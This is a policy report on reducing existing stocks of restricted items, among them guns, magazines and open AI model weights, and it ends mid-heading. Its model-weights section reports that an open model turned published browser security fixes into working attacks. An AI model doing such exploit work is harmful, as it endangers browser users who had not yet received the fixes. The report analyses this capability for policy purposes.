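# Legacy stocks in arms and technology control: grandfathering, buybacks, amnesties and attrition

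## What a legacy stock is and how it can be reduced

A legacy stock is the set of items already in circulation when a restriction on them takes effect. Examples include the rifles in private hands when a parliament bans that type, the refrigerant inside working refrigerators when a treaty ends its production, and the copies of a program on people's disks when its author has to stop distributing it. Most restrictions act on the flow, meaning new items that enter circulation through production, import, theft or copying. The legal part of the flow is comparatively easy to stop, because a state usually knows its factories and importers and can license them. A ban on new items does not remove the existing stock, which is spread among thousands or millions of holders.

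The stock of guns in the United States is far larger than the number added each year. Between 2016 and 2020, gunmakers in the country produced a little over 9 million guns a year and importers brought in just under 5 million more, according to figures that The Trace (2023), a newsroom covering gun violence, took from the federal firearms bureau. The same count put the stock at about 352 million. A law that ended all production and imports would therefore have left the country with about 4 percent fewer guns after a year than it would otherwise have had.

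### What a government can do with existing items

The cheapest course is grandfathering, which leaves existing items legal while new ones face a ban or stricter rules. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) traced the practice through American federal, state and local law and explained why it is so common. Building a new plant to a higher standard usually costs less than refitting an old one, changing the rules midway looks unfair, and current owners can organise against a rule while future buyers mostly can't.

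Grandfathering also tends to keep old items in use for longer. In the model of car scrapping that Stavins uses, an owner scraps a car when its value in working order, minus its scrap value, is less than the repair bill. If a car is worth $3,000 running and $500 as scrap, the owner will scrap it rather than pay for a $2,800 repair. If tougher standards for new cars raise the used car's running value to $4,000, the owner will repair it. The studies Stavins reviews confirm this delay in scrapping for durable goods under environmental rules. An outright ban on new items should have the same effect, probably a stronger one, though this extrapolates from his evidence.

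A closed register, a stricter form of grandfathering, is an official list of permitted existing items that takes no new entries. Any item missing from the list is illegal, even if its owner says it is old enough to qualify. Lawmakers can build the list into the definition of a grandfathered item. Under the Rhode Island legislature's *H 5436* (2025), a bill on assault weapons, a weapon counts as grandfathered only if it has a certificate of possession.

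Other methods collect the items. In a buyback, the state pays owners to surrender them, and the buyback is compulsory if keeping the item becomes a crime. UN CASA coordinates the small-arms work of more than 20 United Nations bodies. Its standard *Collection of illicit and unwanted small arms and light weapons* (2012) recommends paying the market rate to people who held a gun legally until the law changed. UN CASA is wary of cash, however, because owners can hand in broken guns and spend the money on better ones, and the extra demand can draw new weapons into the area.

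An amnesty is a period in which people can surrender or register illegally held items without prosecution. UN CASA expects it to work best when the threat of prosecution afterward is credible, so the police have to enforce the law strictly once the period ends. An amnesty that allows registration can shrink the illegal stock without removing any guns, since it turns unlicensed weapons into licensed ones. This makes the usual measure of success harder to interpret. That measure, the compliance share, is the fraction of the affected stock that owners surrendered, registered or destroyed. A compliance share of 90 percent could mean that nearly all of those items were destroyed or that owners registered and kept nearly all of them.

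Recovery is the retrieval of items looted or stolen from official stores, typically after a government has lost control of its depots. Verified destruction is the destruction of declared items in front of an outside inspector, whose certificate covers only what the owner declared. The international ban on chemical weapons relies on this method.

A government can also leave the items alone and wait for attrition, which is the shrinkage of a stock through wear, loss, leakage, retirement or disuse, without seizure or purchase. Or the government can control something the items depend on. That may be a consumable, which an item uses up in operation, such as ammunition or refrigerant. It may also be a complement, which is anything else the item needs to be useful, such as a battery, a computer or a hosting service. A rifle without cartridges is still part of the stock, but its owner can't do much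 with it.

### How fast attrition works

If a stock loses a constant fraction λ of itself each year and nothing new comes in, its size after t years is

S(t) = S₀e^(−λt)

where S₀ is the starting size. The half-life, the time in which attrition halves the stock, is ln 2/λ, or roughly 0.69 divided by the yearly rate.

If a stock of 200,000 items shrinks by 1 percent a year, 200,000 × e^(−0.4), or about 134,000, remain after 40 years, and half remain after 69 years. A buyback that collected half the items in a single year would reduce the stock as much as those 69 years of attrition.

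The 1 percent comes from research on American guns, and it is a soft number. Philip Cook, a public policy scholar at Duke University, needed a rate for guns that break, go to the smelter or leave the country illegally. He told The Trace that he knew it was above zero, doubted that it was as high as 5 percent, and used 1 percent as a "what if". The resulting total did agree with what gun owners reported in his survey. But The Trace (2021), after going through the ways in which guns leave circulation, guessed at fewer than 500,000 a year out of some 393 million civilian guns, which is at most about 0.13 percent. Theft hardly helps, because a stolen gun usually just changes hands. The choice of rate matters a great deal:

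| Yearly attrition | Half-life | Left of 200,000 after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | about 530 years | 190,000 |
| 1% | 69 years | 134,000 |
| 5% | 14 years | 27,000 |

The formula also assumes that a new item is as likely to leave the stock as an old one. The Trace (2023), in an update to its count, noted that a flat rate may overstate losses after a sales boom, when much of the stock is nearly new. A stock of durable goods probably shrinks more slowly at first than the exponential curve predicts.

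If F new items enter the stock each year, it approaches F/λ instead of zero. In the example, 2,000 new items a year, whether smuggled or home-made, would replace exactly what attrition removes, and the stock would stay at 200,000. Even 1,000 a year would leave 167,000 items after 40 years, and the total would never fall below 100,000. A restriction that stops 99 percent of a large flow can therefore still fail to shrink the stock, if the remaining 1 percent matches the losses.

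The United States has no general ban on new guns, and its stock is growing. At Cook's rate, about 3.5 million guns disappear each year, while roughly 14 million new ones are added. Using surveys of owners, *The Stock and Flow of U.S. Firearms* (Azrael, Hepburn and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the civilian stock grew from about 192 million in the mid-1990s to about 265 million in 2015.

### Why copying changes the sum

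All of this arithmetic treats inflow as coming from outside the stock. When holders can copy an item, new items come from the stock itself. Their number depends on how many old ones are left and how much people want them, so removing most of the stock achieves much less than it would with rifles.

If N people each hold a copy of a file, and a campaign eliminates each copy independently with probability q, the probability that no copy survives is q^N. With N = 10,000 and q = 0.999, a higher success rate than any gun buyback could hope for, that probability is about 0.00005, or one in 20,000, and ten copies survive on average. A buyback that left only ten of 10,000 rifles would be a great success, but a single surviving copy of a file can restore the whole stock, since doubling it 14 times produces more than 16,000 copies. For an even chance of eliminating every copy, the campaign would need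 a miss rate of only about one in 14,000.

Treating each copy's removal as independent is a simplification. Many copies may sit on one hosting platform, where a single takedown removes them all, which would make complete removal likelier than q^N suggests. But holders also differ, and a few will hide their copies deliberately or live where the campaign has no reach. However the cases are linked, the chance of eliminating every copy can't exceed the chance of eliminating the copy that is hardest to remove. If one capable holder is determined to keep a copy, removing the other 9,999 does little to make elimination likelier, though it does make the file harder for a casual user to find.

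### Model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored as ordinary computer files, which cost next to nothing to copy. Training a leading model, by contrast, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

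Developers choose how much access to give to their models. With a hosted model, users send requests to servers run by the developer or another provider, and the provider can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. It is usually not fully "open source", because the developer withholds the training code and data. Researchers and small companies benefit greatly from open weights because they can study a model, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it on private data without sending that data to anyone. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see this happen.

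Once an AI model's weights are public, Bengio and colleagues write, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies." Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, described in 2024 how the French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. The agency concluded that restrictions work best on models that developers have not yet released widely. In effect, policy can reach the flow of new models much more easily than the stock of copies already in circulation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of regulation in several jurisdictions, also treats release as irreversible.

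None of this mattered much while open-weight models could do little. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which matched a leading OpenAI model on a number of tests, and in August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019. These models mostly answered questions. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the mid-2026 releases GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that earn closed developers their money. In an agentic task, the model acts over many steps, for instance by writing a program, running it and fixing what fails.

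An AI agent that can do useful work can also do harmful work. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet been delivered to users. If a hosted model were used this way, its provider could block the accounts involved.

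Estimates differ on how far the open models trail. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its combined index of benchmarks and six to seven months for cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private-test estimate may be more accurate, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the gap widening. The exact figure matters less for the stock problem than its order of magnitude. If the lag stays at months, an ability that first appears in a hosted model, where someone can withdraw it, will within about a year be in files that nobody can withdraw.

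### Five questions about any stock

The methods that might reduce a legacy stock depend on the items and who holds them. The same five questions apply to a machine gun, a cylinder of refrigerant and a file of model weights.

1. Can anyone count the items? Without a count there is no compliance share and no way to know when the job is done. Even for American guns, the 265 million that Azrael and colleagues estimated for 2015 and the 393 million that the Small Arms Survey, a Geneva research project, estimated for 2018 are much further apart than three years of sales can explain.

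2. Do they wear out? A retired Secret Service agent who now runs a gun-destruction charity told The Trace that many American guns could stay in circulation for a century or more if production stopped tomorrow. Refrigerant leaks. A file doesn't decay as long as someone moves it to a new disk now and then.

3. Can holders copy them, and at what cost? Machining a rifle takes tools and skill. Duplicating a file takes neither.

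4. Do they depend on a supply? This is where weights look more like physical goods. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. At one byte each that makes a file of 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive but far exceeds the memory of an ordinary computer. The NTIA expects large models to run in commercial data centres more often than small ones, which gives legal measures such as takedown requests more to act on.

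5. Do their holders want to keep them? UN CASA warns that people who own guns for protection are unlikely to give them up before they feel safer, whatever the state offers. Where holders have lost interest, or can get something better for nothing, a stock may fall out of use with no programme at all.

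## American machine guns and magazines: grandfathering with and without a register

Congress has twice banned new weapons while letting owners keep the ones they had. In 1986 it banned new machine guns, which federal law defines as guns that fire more than one shot per pull of the trigger. A federal register already listed every machine gun that a civilian could lawfully own. In 1994 Congress banned new semi-automatic "assault weapons" and large ammunition magazines, for which no register existed. A semi-automatic fires one shot per pull and reloads itself.

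### From a tax to a closed register

The National Firearms Act of 1934 required owners to register machine guns with the Treasury and put a $200 tax on making or transferring one. Congress used the tax to discourage or end the trade in weapons it associated with gangsters, not to raise money, according to *National Firearms Act*, a short history by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. A machine gun then cost about $200 on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Firearms Act and P.L. 119-21* (2025), so the tax roughly doubled the price.

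Congress also acted early, while few people owned machine guns. *United States v. Berger* (Bibas 2026) recounts that police and law-abiding buyers had shown little interest in the Thompson, the first widely available model, and that at least 29 states banned possession of machine guns between 1925 and 1934.

Under the 1934 Act, anyone holding an unregistered gun had to register it, but doing so amounted to a confession, and the Treasury could pass the details to state prosecutors. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that this violated the right against self-incrimination. The ruling made the Act almost unenforceable, so Congress amended it the same year. Congress stopped prosecutors from using registration papers as evidence of past or simultaneous offences, and dropped the duty to register a gun one already held. It also opened a one-month amnesty, from 2 November to 1 December 1968, in which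 people could register machine guns without fear of prosecution.

Many of the guns registered during the amnesty were souvenirs of the Second World War and Korea. Iannamico wrote in the collectors' magazine *Small Arms Review* in 2017 that other owners stayed away because they hadn't heard of the amnesty or didn't trust the government. Owners who missed the amnesty have had no way to register their guns since.

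Newly made machine guns could still be registered until 1986, when William Hughes, a New Jersey congressman, added an amendment to the Firearm Owners' Protection Act. It made it a crime to possess or transfer a machine gun, with exceptions for government bodies and for guns lawfully owned before 19 May 1986. The House had adopted the amendment on 10 April, so manufacturers had more than five weeks' notice. This notice enlarged the stock that Congress was trying to cap, because many manufacturers worked overtime to make and register guns before the deadline. Some also registered small conversion parts, because federal law counts each one as a machine gun.

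A civilian can still buy one of the registered guns. The buyer pays the $200 tax and sends ATF an application with fingerprints and a photograph. ATF runs a background check and, if it approves the sale, records the new owner and returns the application with a tax stamp. The buyer may take the gun home only after the stamped application is returned.

Since 1 January 2026 the tax has been zero for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and most other items under the 1934 Act, but Congress kept it for machine guns and for destructive devices such as grenades. By June 2026, background checks for items under the Act were running 177 percent above the previous year, according to *The Best Year for the Second Amendment Since Heller* (2026), a review by the gun-rights site Gun Talk. Even a $200 tax had apparently held demand back, though some of those buyers had probably just waited for January.

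The surviving tax on machine guns also gives their registration a legal basis. In August 2026 Wesley Hendrix, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the government could not enforce registration of the untaxed items against the plaintiffs. He reasoned that Congress had based the Act on its power to tax, and that these items no longer raise any revenue (Schonfeld, 2026, *Federal regulations on firearm silencers, some guns cannot stand, judge rules*). Machine guns still do, so the ruling doesn't reach them. The Justice Department argues that Congress's power over interstate commerce would support the Act even without the tax.

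### How fast the registered guns disappear

Since no gun can lawfully join the civilian register, successive counts ought to give a clean measurement of attrition. ATF found 182,619 transferable machine guns, meaning those that a civilian can buy, after an audit in November 2007, according to Brown, in *182,619*, a column for collectors. On 24 February 2016 it counted 175,977. A collectors' association won the release of that figure from ATF, and The Truth About Guns, a gun-rights site, published it. The register had lost 6,642 guns in eight and a quarter years, or about 800 a year. The yearly rate of attrition is

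λ = ln(182,619 / 175,977) / 8.25 ≈ 0.0045

which is 0.45 percent a year and implies a half-life of about 154 years. Half of the guns on the register in 2007 would still be there in about 2160.

That rate is plausible and lies between the 0.13 percent and 1 percent that researchers and journalists have guessed for American guns in general. Owners take care of something so valuable. Some guns leave the register when police confiscate and destroy them. Brown also tells of a widow who asked ATF to collect and destroy her late husband's nearly 100 guns, which would be about an eighth of an average year's losses.

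Small errors in the records, however, greatly change the estimated half-life. It is about 330 years if the 2016 count was 2 percent too low and about 100 years if the count was 2 percent too high. The collectors' association warned of this sort of error because clerks had entered records by hand into separate systems. In July 2025 the government gave a court a much higher number, which appears in the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Morgan* (2025).

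| Date | Transferable machine guns | Implied yearly change since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 1986 | about 250,000 (rough estimate) | |
| November 2007 | 182,619 | −1.5% |
| February 2016 | 175,977 | −0.45% |
| June 2025 | about 234,718 | +3.1% |

The rise after 2016 can't reflect real additions, since the law allows none. ATF said that the 2025 figure may include guns that no longer work, guns held by government bodies or licensed businesses, and guns whose owners live abroad. A wider definition, corrected records or both probably explain the jump, which is almost nine times the entire decline between 2007 and 2016. The steep fall before 2007 is no more reliable, because it compares a rough estimate with an audited count. One can safely conclude little more than that most of the 1986 stock still exists after 40 years, so the 150-year half-life is a reasonable guess at best.

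The register also lists machine guns that ordinary civilians can't buy. In 2016 it held 17,020 dealers' samples from before the cut-off and 297,667 later guns, which only government bodies and certain licensed businesses may have. Congress did not cap their number, and some are diverted. Brad Wendt, an Iowa police chief who also owned a gun shop, bought machine guns in his department's name and resold them at a profit. An appeals court let his five-year sentence stand, according to *The Legal List*, a digest of gun cases.

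### What a place on the register is worth

Machine guns sold slowly before the freeze. In Iannamico's account, a Colt M16A1 rifle cost $500 in 1984, and a Sten, a crude wartime submachine gun with some new parts, cost about $125. Buyers balked at paying $200 in tax on a $125 gun. Curtis Earl, the best-known dealer of the time, printed a graph in his catalogues showing prices rising 2,080 percent between 1965 and 1979. He called this an average of 149 percent a year, although the compound rate is only about 25 percent. Earl was advertising machine guns as an investment, and Iannamico remembers prices rising very slowly, so the evidence on prices before 1986 is poor.

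One collector recalls that prices of registered machine guns doubled overnight when the register closed, and that by 2017 many cost about as much as a new car. The collector remembers the M16A1 costing $500 in 1984, or about $1,190 in 2017 dollars. At a 2017 price of, say, $25,000, it had become 21 times as expensive in real terms, an increase of nearly 10 percent a year for 33 years. These recollections are not a proper price index, but no plausible correction would remove an increase of that size.

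Conversion parts show the effect of the register better than whole guns do. Around 1980, dealers advertised conversion parts for the AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, at $10 to $29. A registered part now costs about as much as a registered M16A1. The part is cheap to make, so almost all of its price comes from its registration.

Stavins's model of car scrapping predicts that owners of items that have become this valuable will repair them, lock them up and leave them to their heirs. Some owners sell because prices are high, but a sale only moves the gun to somebody else. Closing the register probably lengthened the half-life of the guns on it and put them out of reach of most buyers, including most criminals.

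### Crime and the new illegal supply

Registered machine guns are rarely used in crimes. Gun-rights writers usually count two killings with them since 1934, one committed by a police officer. No official data series exists to check this count, but even 20 killings would be very few for a stock of this size over 90 years. The 1986 freeze explains little of this, because owners had already registered these guns and been approved before it, and people willing to do that are unlikely to commit serious crimes.

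Most of the machine guns that police now seize are unregistered. A conversion device is a small part that makes a semi-automatic pistol or rifle fire automatically. ATF's 2023 trafficking assessment reported that the bureau took 814 of these devices into custody between 2012 and 2016, and 5,454 between 2017 and 2021. Buyers order them from sellers abroad, and some people 3D-print them.

Seizures depend on police attention as well as supply, and officers will find more of these small parts once they learn to recognise them. But police also miss many. If, for illustration, they found one device in ten, about 55,000 entered circulation in those five years, equal to nearly a third of the registered stock.

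Recent prosecutions are consistent with this. Tamori Morgan, the defendant in the Tenth Circuit case, had an automatic rifle and a conversion device for a Glock pistol. Jamaion Wilson, whose Texas case the Fifth Circuit decided (Willett 2026), had used a converted handgun to kill a man who sold him a fake gun. Joseph Berger kept 13 automatic weapons in Pennsylvania, none of them on the register, and agents found evidence that he and his father had bought conversion parts.

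The 1986 freeze ended the legal inflow of new machine guns into private hands but did much less to stop the illegal inflow. At the time, it seemed that only a workshop could produce a machine gun. Now a cheap part is enough to convert a semi-automatic gun into one, so the tens of millions of semi-automatic guns in private hands are, in effect, a stock of potential machine guns.

### The freeze in court

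Since 2008 the Supreme Court has read the Second Amendment as protecting weapons "in common use" for lawful purposes, so the size of a stock has become legal evidence. Morgan cited 740,000 registered machine guns. The government replied that most belonged to government bodies and that civilians had only 175,977. The Tenth Circuit upheld the ban in September 2025 because Morgan had not shown that people commonly use machine guns for self-defence. Judge Bibas, writing for the Third Circuit, reached the same result a year later.

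The Fifth Circuit has come much closer to reopening the question. In April 2026 its judges voted 10 to 7 against rehearing Wilson's case as a full court. Two of the ten said they might take up the ban in a future case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Signals Interest in Challenge to Machine-Gun Ban* (2026). In November, in *Temple Gun Club v. Blanche* (2026), the judges voted 9 to 8 against a full-court hearing of a gun club's argument that the ban exceeds Congress's power over commerce. A new petition against the ban reached the Supreme Court that month, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/16/2026* (2026). If the ban were struck down, manufacturers could sell new machine guns to civilians, and the price of the old ones would collapse.

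The common-use test is somewhat circular, because a closed register keeps a weapon rare and that rarity then helps the government defend the ban in court.

### The 1994 ban and the magazines nobody had counted

The federal ban of 1994 covered magazines holding more than ten rounds and semi-automatic assault weapons, which Congress defined by model name and by features such as a folding stock. It exempted those that people lawfully owned when it took effect, and it expired on 13 September 2004 (Congressional Research Service, *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, 2004). Owners could go on selling exempt items without registering them, and old magazines looked much like new ones.

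The criminologist Christopher Koper evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, first with Jeffrey Roth in the late 1990s and then in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (2004). He estimated that in 1994 Americans owned 1.5 million assault weapons and about 25 million guns with large magazines. Because the ban applied in every state, he had no unaffected states to use for comparison. He instead compared the share of guns recovered by police in several cities that were assault weapons or had large magazines, before and after 1994. Using shares made him less likely to mistake the general fall in gun crime during the 1990s for an effect of the ban, but he could still have missed other influences on criminals' choice of guns.

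Assault weapons' share of crime guns fell by between 17 and 72 percent, depending on the city. Most of the fall came from assault pistols. Criminal use of assault rifles did not clearly decline, partly because it was rare and partly because manufacturers sold close copies without the banned features. The Washington Times (2004) reported Koper's point that manufacturers could make a banned gun legal by removing a few features, most of which had little to do with how the gun worked.

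Koper found no fall in the use of large magazines in crime through at least the late 1990s. In Baltimore, Milwaukee, Louisville and Anchorage, crimes with other guns that had large magazines held steady or rose, offsetting the decline in crimes with assault weapons. Koper attributed this to the immense stock of exempt magazines, which was still growing because the exemption also covered old magazines from abroad. Importers brought in nearly 5 million by 2000 and had permission to import more than 40 million others.

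Arithmetic suggests that ten years was far too short for attrition to reduce the stock much. At 1 percent attrition a year, the stock of 1.5 million assault weapons would have shrunk by fewer than 150,000 before the ban expired. If each of the 25 million guns had just one magazine, imports of about 800,000 magazines a year would have replaced losses of up to 3.2 percent a year. Most owners have several magazines, so the true break-even rate was lower, but the further 40 million magazines permitted for import would have far exceeded any plausible losses.

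Assault weapon prices behaved differently from machine gun prices. Roth and Koper found that prices of the banned weapons rose by about 50 percent while Congress was debating the law. Manufacturers responded by producing more than a year's extra supply of assault weapons and legal substitutes. After the ban took effect, prices fell nearly to their old level. Dealers had plenty of exempt guns to sell, and buyers could get near-copies instead. A freeze makes an item scarce only if the exempt stock is small and the item has no close substitute.

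Koper expected a renewed ban's effects on gun violence to be "small at best and perhaps too small for reliable measurement." He also thought it too early for a final verdict, and later evidence from Virginia suggests he was right to wait. A *Washington Post* analysis of police records there found large magazines on about 10 percent of recovered guns in 2004 and on 22 percent in 2010, after the ban had lapsed. The exempt stock may have begun to run down by 2004. But the data cover only one state, and magazine sales boomed for other reasons after 2004.

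Americans now own an estimated 24 million AR-style rifles and more than 100 million large magazines, according to *A Big Third Circuit Ruling on America's Rifle*, in the National Rifle Association's magazine *American Rifleman*. The categories differ from Koper's, but the stock has clearly grown enormously. This growth has changed the legal position, because a stock that a government leaves alone for long enough can make a later restriction unlawful. In 2025 Justice Brett Kavanaugh saw a strong argument that AR-15s are in common use, because millions of people own them. At a hearing on 2 December 2026 about bans in Connecticut and Cook County, Illinois, the justices seemed evenly divided, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026). A ruling against those bans could threaten similar laws in California, Maryland and New York, and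 affect challenges over magazines, writes Gooding (2026) in *Supreme Court to decide whether AR-15 bans violate Second Amendment*.

### State attempts to register guns after the sale

Several states have tried to build the register that Congress left out in 1994. New York's SAFE Act of 2013 let owners keep their assault weapons if they registered them by April 2014. A lawsuit forced the state police to publish the results in 2015, which showed that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 weapons. Estimates of the total number in the state, mostly from the gun industry, ran to about a million, which would mean that owners registered about 4 percent of them.

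Connecticut did better, receiving about 50,000 applications by its deadline at the start of 2014. Estimates of the number of unregistered weapons ranged from about 50,000 to 350,000, so compliance was between 13 and 50 percent.

In Illinois, 29,357 people had filed declarations by the deadline of 1 January 2024, or 1.2 percent of the state's roughly 2.4 million licensed gun owners. Most of the state's licensed owners may have had nothing to declare. If one in five had something to declare, about 6 percent of the affected owners complied.

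All these percentages depend on guesses about how many weapons there were, and the industry had reason to guess high. Even so, only a very large error would bring New York's share to one half. Some owners refused to register in open protest. Others presumably expected a register to lead to confiscation, and they could see that the police had little chance of finding an unregistered rifle in a cupboard.

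The machine-gun register avoided most of this trouble because guns usually entered it when somebody made or sold them. A manufacturer had to register a gun to sell it. A state that starts a register after the sale depends on the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of owners, who have less reason to register because they already have the item.

### Bump stocks: neither grandfathering nor payment

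In December 2018 the federal government tried to eliminate all existing bump stocks when ATF reclassified them as machine guns. These attachments let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. A gunman in Las Vegas had used them in October 2017 in the deadliest mass shooting by one person in American history. ATF had earlier told manufacturers that bump stocks were legal, and it estimated that Americans had bought between 280,000 and 520,000 of them.

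Bump stocks were made after 1986, so owners could not add them to the closed register. They had until 26 March 2019 to destroy them or hand them to ATF, without compensation, whereas Australia and New Zealand have paid owners of newly banned guns. RW Arms, a Texas dealer, gave up its inventory of about 60,000 for shredding. It had little choice, since it had a warehouse of stock and could lose its licence. Private owners could destroy theirs at home without telling anyone, so the share who complied is unknown.

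In June 2024 the Supreme Court struck down ATF's bump stock rule 6–3 in *Garland v. Cargill*. The majority held that a rifle with a bump stock still fires only one shot for each function of the trigger, so ATF had no power to treat it as a machine gun. Owners who had obeyed the rule had lost their bump stocks needlessly, while those who had ignored it could again keep theirs legally, except in states with their own bans.

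## Buybacks and amnesties in Australia, New Zealand and Canada

On 28 April 1996 a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur, a historic site in Tasmania. Australia's governments responded by banning such guns, including those people already owned, and paying owners who surrendered them. They had collected about 640,000 guns by October 1997, whereas the United States had collected none under its 1994 ban, which let owners keep the guns they already had.

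### How the 1996–97 buyback worked

Australia's constitution leaves gun ownership to the states and lets the federal government control imports. Queensland and Tasmania had blocked national rules for years. John Howard, who had become prime minister that March, could act quickly because officials had been drafting such rules since the 1980s, according to Alpers and Ghazarian in *The ‘perfect storm’ of gun control*. On 10 May, twelve days after the killings, ministers from every state and territory agreed to his plan. Howard had let them know that he would otherwise hold a referendum to take away their power over gun law. Between 90 and 95 percent of the public supported the plan, so he would probably have won.

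The agreement banned nearly all semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, as well as pump-action shotguns. Farmers and professional shooters could apply to keep the less powerful types. Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory also wanted to let ordinary owners keep a gun after "crimping", an alteration that limited it to two shots before reloading. Supporters expected this to save A$100 million in compensation. Simon Chapman, a public health researcher who campaigned for the ban, writes in *The main reforms* that Howard rejected the idea after the Defence Department advised that an owner could reverse the alteration within an hour.

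A working group of officials, valuers and a gun dealer set the prices. It used magazine advertisements, importers' price lists and advice from leading retailers to value about 340 models, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). The group used values from March 1996, before the killings, and every state used the same list so that owners would not take their guns to whichever state paid most. Prices ranged from A$60 to A$10,000. The Sporting Shooters' Association, which fought the ban, surveyed its members and found that about two-thirds of those with an opinion were satisfied with what they received.

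Parliament paid for the scheme by raising the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps fund public health insurance, by 0.2 percentage points for one year. The states ran the collection. Victoria was among the first to start, in late winter 1996, and Queensland was the last, in January 1997. Victoria paid cash on the spot, while New South Wales posted a cheque about two weeks later. Television crews filmed machines crushing the guns and loading the scrap into smelters.

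The buyback closed on 30 September 1997. From the next day, anyone who still had a banned gun without an exemption faced a heavy fine or prison, with a maximum of fourteen years in New South Wales. Courts gave much lighter sentences, at least for lesser offences. One study found that of 284 people convicted in that state of having a gun without a licence, only eleven went to prison.

The payments also brought in weapons the planners had not expected. Machine guns, rocket launchers and flamethrowers had been illegal for years, but a federal office told the states it would reimburse them for buying these too. The 1996 law did not cover such payments, so Parliament had to pass a second law after the states had spent at least A$7.5 million. The Northern Territory paid about A$20,000 each for old aircraft cannon that Queensland was buying for about A$2,500. A Tasmanian dealer received about A$2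 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts.

### Reconciling the totals

The published totals differ mainly because guns kept arriving after the buyback closed. Chapman gives the first count below. *Australia* (Reuter and Mouzos, 2003), the earliest full evaluation of the scheme, gives the other two.

| Count | Guns | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | 640,401 | A$304 million |
| 1996–97 | 643,726 | about A$320 million |
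| August 2001 | 659,940 | A$359.6 million |

South Australia accounts for 12,463, or almost two-thirds, of the guns added between the first and last counts. It had stopped paying owners in February 1997, but its amnesty ran until September and its police kept looking for banned guns until January 1999. The state's recorded payments did not rise, so owners probably surrendered most of these guns without compensation. Tasmania, which kept its scheme open, added about 2,500.

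The August 2001 figures also contain addition errors. The state figures add up to 659,690 guns, 250 fewer than the printed total, and A$324.6 million, A$35 million less than the printed total. The lower cost is close to the A$320 million that Reuter and Mouzos give elsewhere, so it is probably more accurate, unless the printed total includes payments missing from the state figures.

Owners received about A$325 million, the states' administration cost about A$57 million, and advertising, training and a police database cost about A$6 million. Reuter and Mouzos put payments to dealers at A$50 million, some of which the figure for owners may already include. The whole scheme therefore cost roughly A$390 million to A$440 million, or about A$590 to A$660 a gun. The often-quoted cost of A$500 million is the amount the government budgeted and expected the levy to raise.

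### What share of the banned guns came in

The share of banned guns that owners handed in is much less certain than the number collected, because nobody knew how many banned guns there were. New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania, which together had more than half of Australia's population, had not required owners to register rifles and shotguns. State officials pooled their guesses and estimated that there were 1.5 million banned guns, which would put the share handed in at about 43 percent.

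A telephone survey in mid-1997 suggested a higher figure. With a quarter of the scheme still to run, about 73 percent of people who said they had owned a banned gun also said they had given up all of them. But people may not admit to a stranger that they are keeping an illegal gun, and the survey measured the share of owners rather than the share of guns. Reuter and Mouzos report a range of 40 to 80 percent for the share of banned guns handed in. About 970,000 banned guns stayed in private hands if the share was 40 percent, and about 160,000 if it was 80 percent.

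Compliance probably also varied by state. Tasmanian police believed owners there had handed in 90 percent, but the share may have been only 50 percent in New South Wales and Queensland, where shooters' groups were stronger.

Even with a register, the share of banned guns surrendered in Victoria is uncertain. The register listed 220,000 newly banned guns. Owners surrendered about 210,000 guns, but a fifth of these had never been registered. They therefore gave up about 168,000 of the listed guns, or 76 percent (Reuter and Mouzos say about 70), plus 42,000 from an unregistered stock of unknown size. Owners may have kept some of the remaining listed guns legally, since farmers could get permission to do so.

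South Australia also had a register, and its police used it to pursue people who had not complied. When they gave up, hundreds of banned guns were still in circulation, according to The Advertiser's *End to Gun Buyback Chase* (1999), compared with more than 52,000 surrendered in the buyback. That would put compliance above 98 percent, but only for guns the police knew about. Theft reports suggest that the banned guns had become scarce there. Thefts of the most tightly restricted types fell from 280 in 1996–97 to fewer than ten in 1998–99, although owners of illegal guns have good reason not to report thefts.

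Britain had better records when it banned handguns in 1997, after a gunman killed 16 schoolchildren and a teacher in Dunblane. In a comment published with Reuter and Mouzos's paper, the economist Jim Leitzel writes that the government first estimated the legal stock at 200,000 and then received 162,353. Much of the gap came from errors in the records, which included handguns that people had permission to buy but never bought, and some rifles listed as handguns. Police forces thought that nearly every licensed owner had complied. Yet recorded gun crime was back near its 1993 peak by 2001, because most of the people committing it did not hold their guns legally.

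### How the total number of guns recovered

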